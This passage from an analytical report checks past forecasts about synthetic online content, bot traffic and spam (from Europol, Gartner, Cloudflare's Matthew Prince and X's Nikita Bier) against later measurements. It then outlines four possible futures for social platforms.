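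A site that wants only human conversation would have to detect the handover to an AI agent some other way, such as by noticing that an account posts around the clock. The credential still limits the damage, because each person can hand over only a few accounts at most, not 10,000. But it doesn't limit how much those accounts post. If 10 million verified people each let an agent post 40 times a day, the platform will carry 400 million machine-written posts a day.

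## Forecasts of platform change and how they have fared

Before ChatGPT existed, people were already predicting that most internet content would be machine-made, often by a specific date, and several of those dates have passed. A forecast is testable if two people who disagree about it could bet on it and later agree on who won. Prediction markets, where people bet money on future events, have to word their questions this way.

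A forecast can be tested only if it has a date, a measure and a threshold, as in "By the end of 2027, Meta will estimate that more than 10% of Facebook's daily users are fake accounts." "Bots will take over social media" has none of these. Hedges can make a forecast as hard to test as a missing date does. For example, a claim that AI "may" produce "up to" 90% of online content is still technically right if the figure turns out to be 3%.

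### Ninety percent synthetic by 2026

The most repeated figure reached a wide audience through *Facing reality?*, a 2022 report on deepfakes by Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol wrote that experts expected "as much as 90%" of online content to be synthetic by 2026. It cited one source, a 2020 book on deepfakes by the author and broadcaster Nina Schick.

Schick also gave a narrower version in an article for ICAEW, a British accountancy body, writing that some experts expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years but allowing that this might be ambitious. At some point "video" seems to have become "content", and the date has also moved. In an interview with Schaefer (2021), *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, Schick evidently expected AI to be making all content "wholly or partially" within five to seven years. *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker,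 specialising in Generative AI*, a speakers' agency page from Riva Media, dates the 90% to 2030.

One of the experts may have been Victor Riparbelli, chief executive of Synthesia, which sells AI video. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalled predicting five years earlier that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. He conceded that the current share was hard to measure and now expects it to get close to 95% "in the coming years". Schick advises both Synthesia and Truepic, which sells technology for authenticating media, according to a profile by SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union. Both companies benefit when customers expect large amounts of synthetic media.

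No measurement comes near 90%. Pew found signs of AI in 10% of web pages, and GPTZero flagged 18% of posts on five social platforms. To get from 10% to 90%, publishers would have to add eight AI pages for every existing page, and no human ones.

The forecast comes closest to being true under Europol's own definition, which covers any media that AI "generated or manipulated". Many phones use machine learning to sharpen photos automatically, so a large share of ordinary snapshots might qualify, but counting them would not help a platform measure bots or slop. Nobody can check the claim for all online content, because there is no full inventory and no agreement on whether to count pages, files or hours of video.

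### Gartner on social media and search

In December 2023, Gartner (2023) predicted that by 2025 half of consumers would "abandon or significantly limit" their use of social media because they thought it was getting worse. In its survey of 263 consumers, 53% thought social media had decayed compared with a year or five years before. Their main complaints were misinformation, toxic users and bots. Gartner was predicting behavior from opinions, the same leap as in step 2 of the four-step claim.

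Whether Gartner's forecast came true depends on what "significantly limit" means, and Gartner didn't define it. GWI found that average time on social media had fallen nearly 10% from its 2022 peak. That is consistent with half of users cutting their time by 20% and the rest changing nothing. Someone who used to spend 2 hours 35 minutes a day would now spend 2 hours 4 minutes, which Gartner could call a significant cut. If half of users had halved their time, the average would have dropped 25%, far more than GWI found. Half of consumers didn't leave, since Meta's apps kept gaining daily users.

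PPC Land's *Social media exodus prediction materializes as users report declining* treated the forecast as coming true because people in online discussions said they were using social media less. People who join such discussions are more likely than others to have cut back, so their comments can't show whether half of consumers did.

Gartner made a better-formed forecast in 2024, predicting that traditional search engine volume would drop 25% by 2026 as people turned to chatbots. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, cautioned that a prediction is "just a guess". Google handles most searches and doesn't regularly publish how many it receives, so outsiders can't check the forecast directly.

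The best indirect evidence against Gartner's forecast is the company's own survey of 377 US consumers, reported in January (Gartner, 2026). Only about a third thought chatbots were as effective as search engines for learning new information, and Gartner concluded that AI tools were "far from replacing traditional channels". A fall of a quarter in searches therefore looks unlikely, although the survey asked about opinions and didn't count searches.

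Forecasts of search volume may miss the traffic that websites lose, because someone who reads Google's AI Overview instead of visiting Reddit or a newspaper has still made a search. Gartner's 2023 release included a more relevant forecast, that visits to brands' sites from unpaid search results would fall by at least 50% by 2028.

### When bots would pass humans

Rijo's *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (2026) traces Cloudflare's forecasts of when bot traffic would pass human traffic. At the Web Summit conference in November 2025, Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, said this would happen in the second half of 2027. In March 2026 Cloudflare moved the date forward to the first half of 2027. OECD's *Cloudflare CEO Predicts AI Bots Will Surpass Human Web Traffic by 2027* (2026) records the warning from that month. In May, Prince's staff reported that the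 crossover had already happened, earlier than either forecast.

Prince correctly predicted the direction of change, but the date he gave was more than a year too late. The error may be larger, since Cloudflare's own figures suggest that bots were already ahead of humans in early 2025. Rynne Whitnah, a technical lead at IBM, similarly said that bots had outnumbered humans "for quite a long time" through search indexing and scraping.

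On other measures, bots haven't passed humans. They made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026. According to ifeng's *Cloudflare CEO称机器人流量首度超越人类* (2026), some critics put the human share of total bandwidth, which includes streaming video, at about 65%. The critics gave no source, but people watching video plausibly use far more data than crawlers reading text.

### Two predictions from X's head of product

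Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, predicted in a post that spam would make iMessage, phone calls and Gmail unusable "in any functional sense" in less than 90 days. *AI-Generated Communication Is Breaking a System Built for Humans* (fezubia, 2026) dates the post to February 11, 2026. According to The Hans India's *X Product Head Warns Spam Could Make Calls, Messages and Emails “Unusable”*, Bier reasoned that OpenClaw, software for building personal AI agents, had removed the technical barrier for anyone wanting to make $50 a day from spam.

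Bier's 90 days ran out on May 12. He set no threshold for "unusable", but people still rely on all three services, so the prediction failed by any ordinary meaning of the word. Good filters limit the effect of cheaper spam. If spammers send an address 1,000 messages a month and the filter stops 99.9%, one gets through. If they send 10,000, ten get through, which is annoying but leaves the inbox usable. Spammers would also have to get much better at evading filters to make these services unusable.

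In March, Bier made a more hopeful forecast, that the financial incentive to spam on X would "decline enormously over the next 30 days and soon be negative". BeInCrypto later reported Bier as saying that no technology existed to fix spam replies and that bots drove 80% of crypto activity. Nobody can check the forecast exactly because X doesn't know what spammers earn. But X was still removing thousands of chatbot accounts in July, which suggests that spam was still profitable.

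X earns money from advertisers and subscribers, so Bier had a reason to present spam as everyone's problem and to promise that X was solving it. Bier stepped down in August and remains an adviser (Hutchinson, 2026, *Head of Product at X steps down*).

### The scores

| Forecast | Measure | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% of online content synthetic by 2026 (Europol, citing Schick) | Share of all content, with no agreed unit | 10% of web pages, 18% of posts on five platforms | Wrong on the available measures; the full total is unmeasurable |
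| Half of consumers leave or sharply limit social media by 2025 (Gartner) | Share of consumers; "significantly limit" undefined | Average time down nearly 10% from 2022; Meta's audience still growing | Wrong about leaving; nobody can score the cutting back |
| Search volume down 25% by 2026 (Gartner) | Number of searches | No regular public count; Gartner itself finds little replacement | Probably wrong |
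| Bots pass humans in late 2027 (Prince) | Share of web page requests | Announced in June 2026, possibly true in 2025 | Right direction, wrong date |
| Calls, iMessage and Gmail unusable by May 12, 2026 (Bier) | None given | All three still in everyday use | Wrong |
| Spamming on X soon unprofitable (Bier, March 2026) | Spammers' profits, which nobody publishes | Mass removals continued in July | Probably wrong |

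Prince's forecast underestimated how fast automation would grow, while Gartner's and Bier's forecasts, like the 90% figure, overestimated how much it would displace human writing or change people's habits.

### Forecasts still open

Prince now expects automated traffic to reach about 1,000 times the human level by around 2031, because bot traffic will keep compounding while human traffic holds steady. In late August, Cloudflare's data on web pages showed about 1.6 bot requests for each human one. To reach 1,000 in five years, that ratio would have to multiply by about 3.6 every year. The ratio for requests of every kind rose only 28% in the past year, and at that pace it would reach about 1.9 in 2031. Prince attached "the giant caveat" that all his earlier predictions on the subject had been wrong.

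Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers and is building a system to charge them, so it gains customers when website owners worry about bots. Brady (2026) reports in *Bots now outnumber human traffic on the web* that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wants AI companies to pay for the traffic.

Gartner (2025) predicts that mobile app use will fall 25% by 2027 as people turn to AI assistants. Meta's growing audience doesn't fit that forecast so far. Gartner's clients include marketing chiefs, who pay for advice on how to respond to such changes.

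Bier gave no date for his broader fear that automation will overwhelm human activity, so it can't be proven wrong. Reddit has provided some evidence against it, reporting that users' exposure to spam fell 20% between January and March 2026, according to *AI Spam Is Creating New Challenges For Social Media* (Roche, 2026). But Sarah Stephenson, a social media director interviewed for the article, pointed out that platforms report only what they detect.

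Alexis Ohanian's expectation of "verifiably human" social media has no date or threshold. A testable version might be that by the end of 2028, at least one platform with 100 million daily users will require everyone who posts to pass a personhood check. Ohanian invests in technology companies and helped relaunch Digg, where bots made verification look necessary. Sam Altman has a more direct interest, since World, which he co-founded, sells proof of personhood. O'Sullivan's "billion little gardens" forecast is also hard to score, because private groups don't publish their membership.

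OpenAI aims to earn $100 billion a year from advertising by the end of the decade. It is too early to judge that target, but the company's ad income for 2026 will probably fall well short of what it expected in April. OpenAI benefits if investors believe the target, especially before a possible stock market listing. Even if OpenAI reaches it, that won't show that the money came from social feeds full of bots, because total advertising might grow or the money might come from search.

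The consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative video could bring more age checks, compulsory AI labels and new challenges in 2026 to Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. Since Deloitte said only that these things could happen, no outcome would prove the prediction wrong. More age checks also wouldn't prove that AI video was the cause, because US states had begun requiring them to protect children before AI video became widespread.

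### Four futures

**Closed and verified platforms.** Spam pushes a platform to make each account more expensive to open, and a company that already sees users' devices and runs age checks can do this most cheaply. If X made false accounts unprofitable, some spammers would move to platforms with weaker checks, which would then have more reason to add similar checks. X's liveness checks and Reddit's login plan are steps toward closed and verified platforms, although bots are only a small part of the reason for Reddit's plan.

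**Feeds built openly on AI content.** A platform may earn more from its own AI clips than from more popular human videos, unless computing is as expensive as it was for Sora. Suppose a video brings in $100 of advertising and its maker gets half, leaving the platform $50. A clip that costs the platform $5 to generate earns it more than that if the clip attracts over $55 of advertising. Riparbelli expects platforms to give away AI tools, fill their feeds with the output and sell ads alongside it. He thinks viewers will eventually stop caring how a video was made, except in formats such as news and sports.

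**Private groups and federated networks.** People who come for human company could move to places where they know who is present. A bot cannot easily enter an invitation-only chat unnoticed, and spammers can make little money on a federated network. Private messaging is already enormous, while federated networks have been losing active users. Much private messaging happens in Meta's apps, however, so people can leave the public feed without leaving Meta. If cheap agents eventually flood private channels, as Bier feared, private groups will lose their main advantage.

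**Falling ad income and paid access.** As AI assistants read pages on people's behalf, fewer people see the ads that fund those pages. "Bots don't click on ads," Prince said. He wants sites to charge crawlers perhaps "a thousandth of a penny" a page, funded by people's subscriptions to AI services. At that price, 1,000 crawler visits would earn one cent, the same as one ad impression at $10 per thousand. Even if Prince's thousandfold forecast proved right, the fees would replace only one ad per human visit, and many pages carry several. Whitnah instead expects more paywalled content for human readers. Large platforms could do both, charging AI companies for data and people for access.

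More than one of these could happen at once, because a company can verify its users, show them AI videos and sell its archive to AI developers.

| Future | Early sign | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed and verified | A large platform requires a personhood check from every new account, instead of only suspicious ones | The platform drops the check because sign-ups collapse, or checked accounts still sell for cents |
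| Openly AI-made feeds | AI-made videos pass a quarter of viewing time on a large platform that doesn't limit their reach | In an experiment, users shielded from AI-made posts stay longer than everyone else |
| Private and federated | Open networks grow for six months without an election, a ban or a change of owner to explain it | Their audiences keep shrinking while AI's share of posts on closed platforms rises |
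| Paid access | Ad prices and impressions fall together at a large platform while the wider economy grows | Platforms keep raising both, as Meta did in 2026 |

The first useful evidence should come early in 2027, when Reddit reports its fourth-quarter audience. Reddit has warned of a 10% to 13% drop, which would leave it with about 113 to 117 million daily users. That drop would support the forecast of a shift to paid access only if advertising income also fell.
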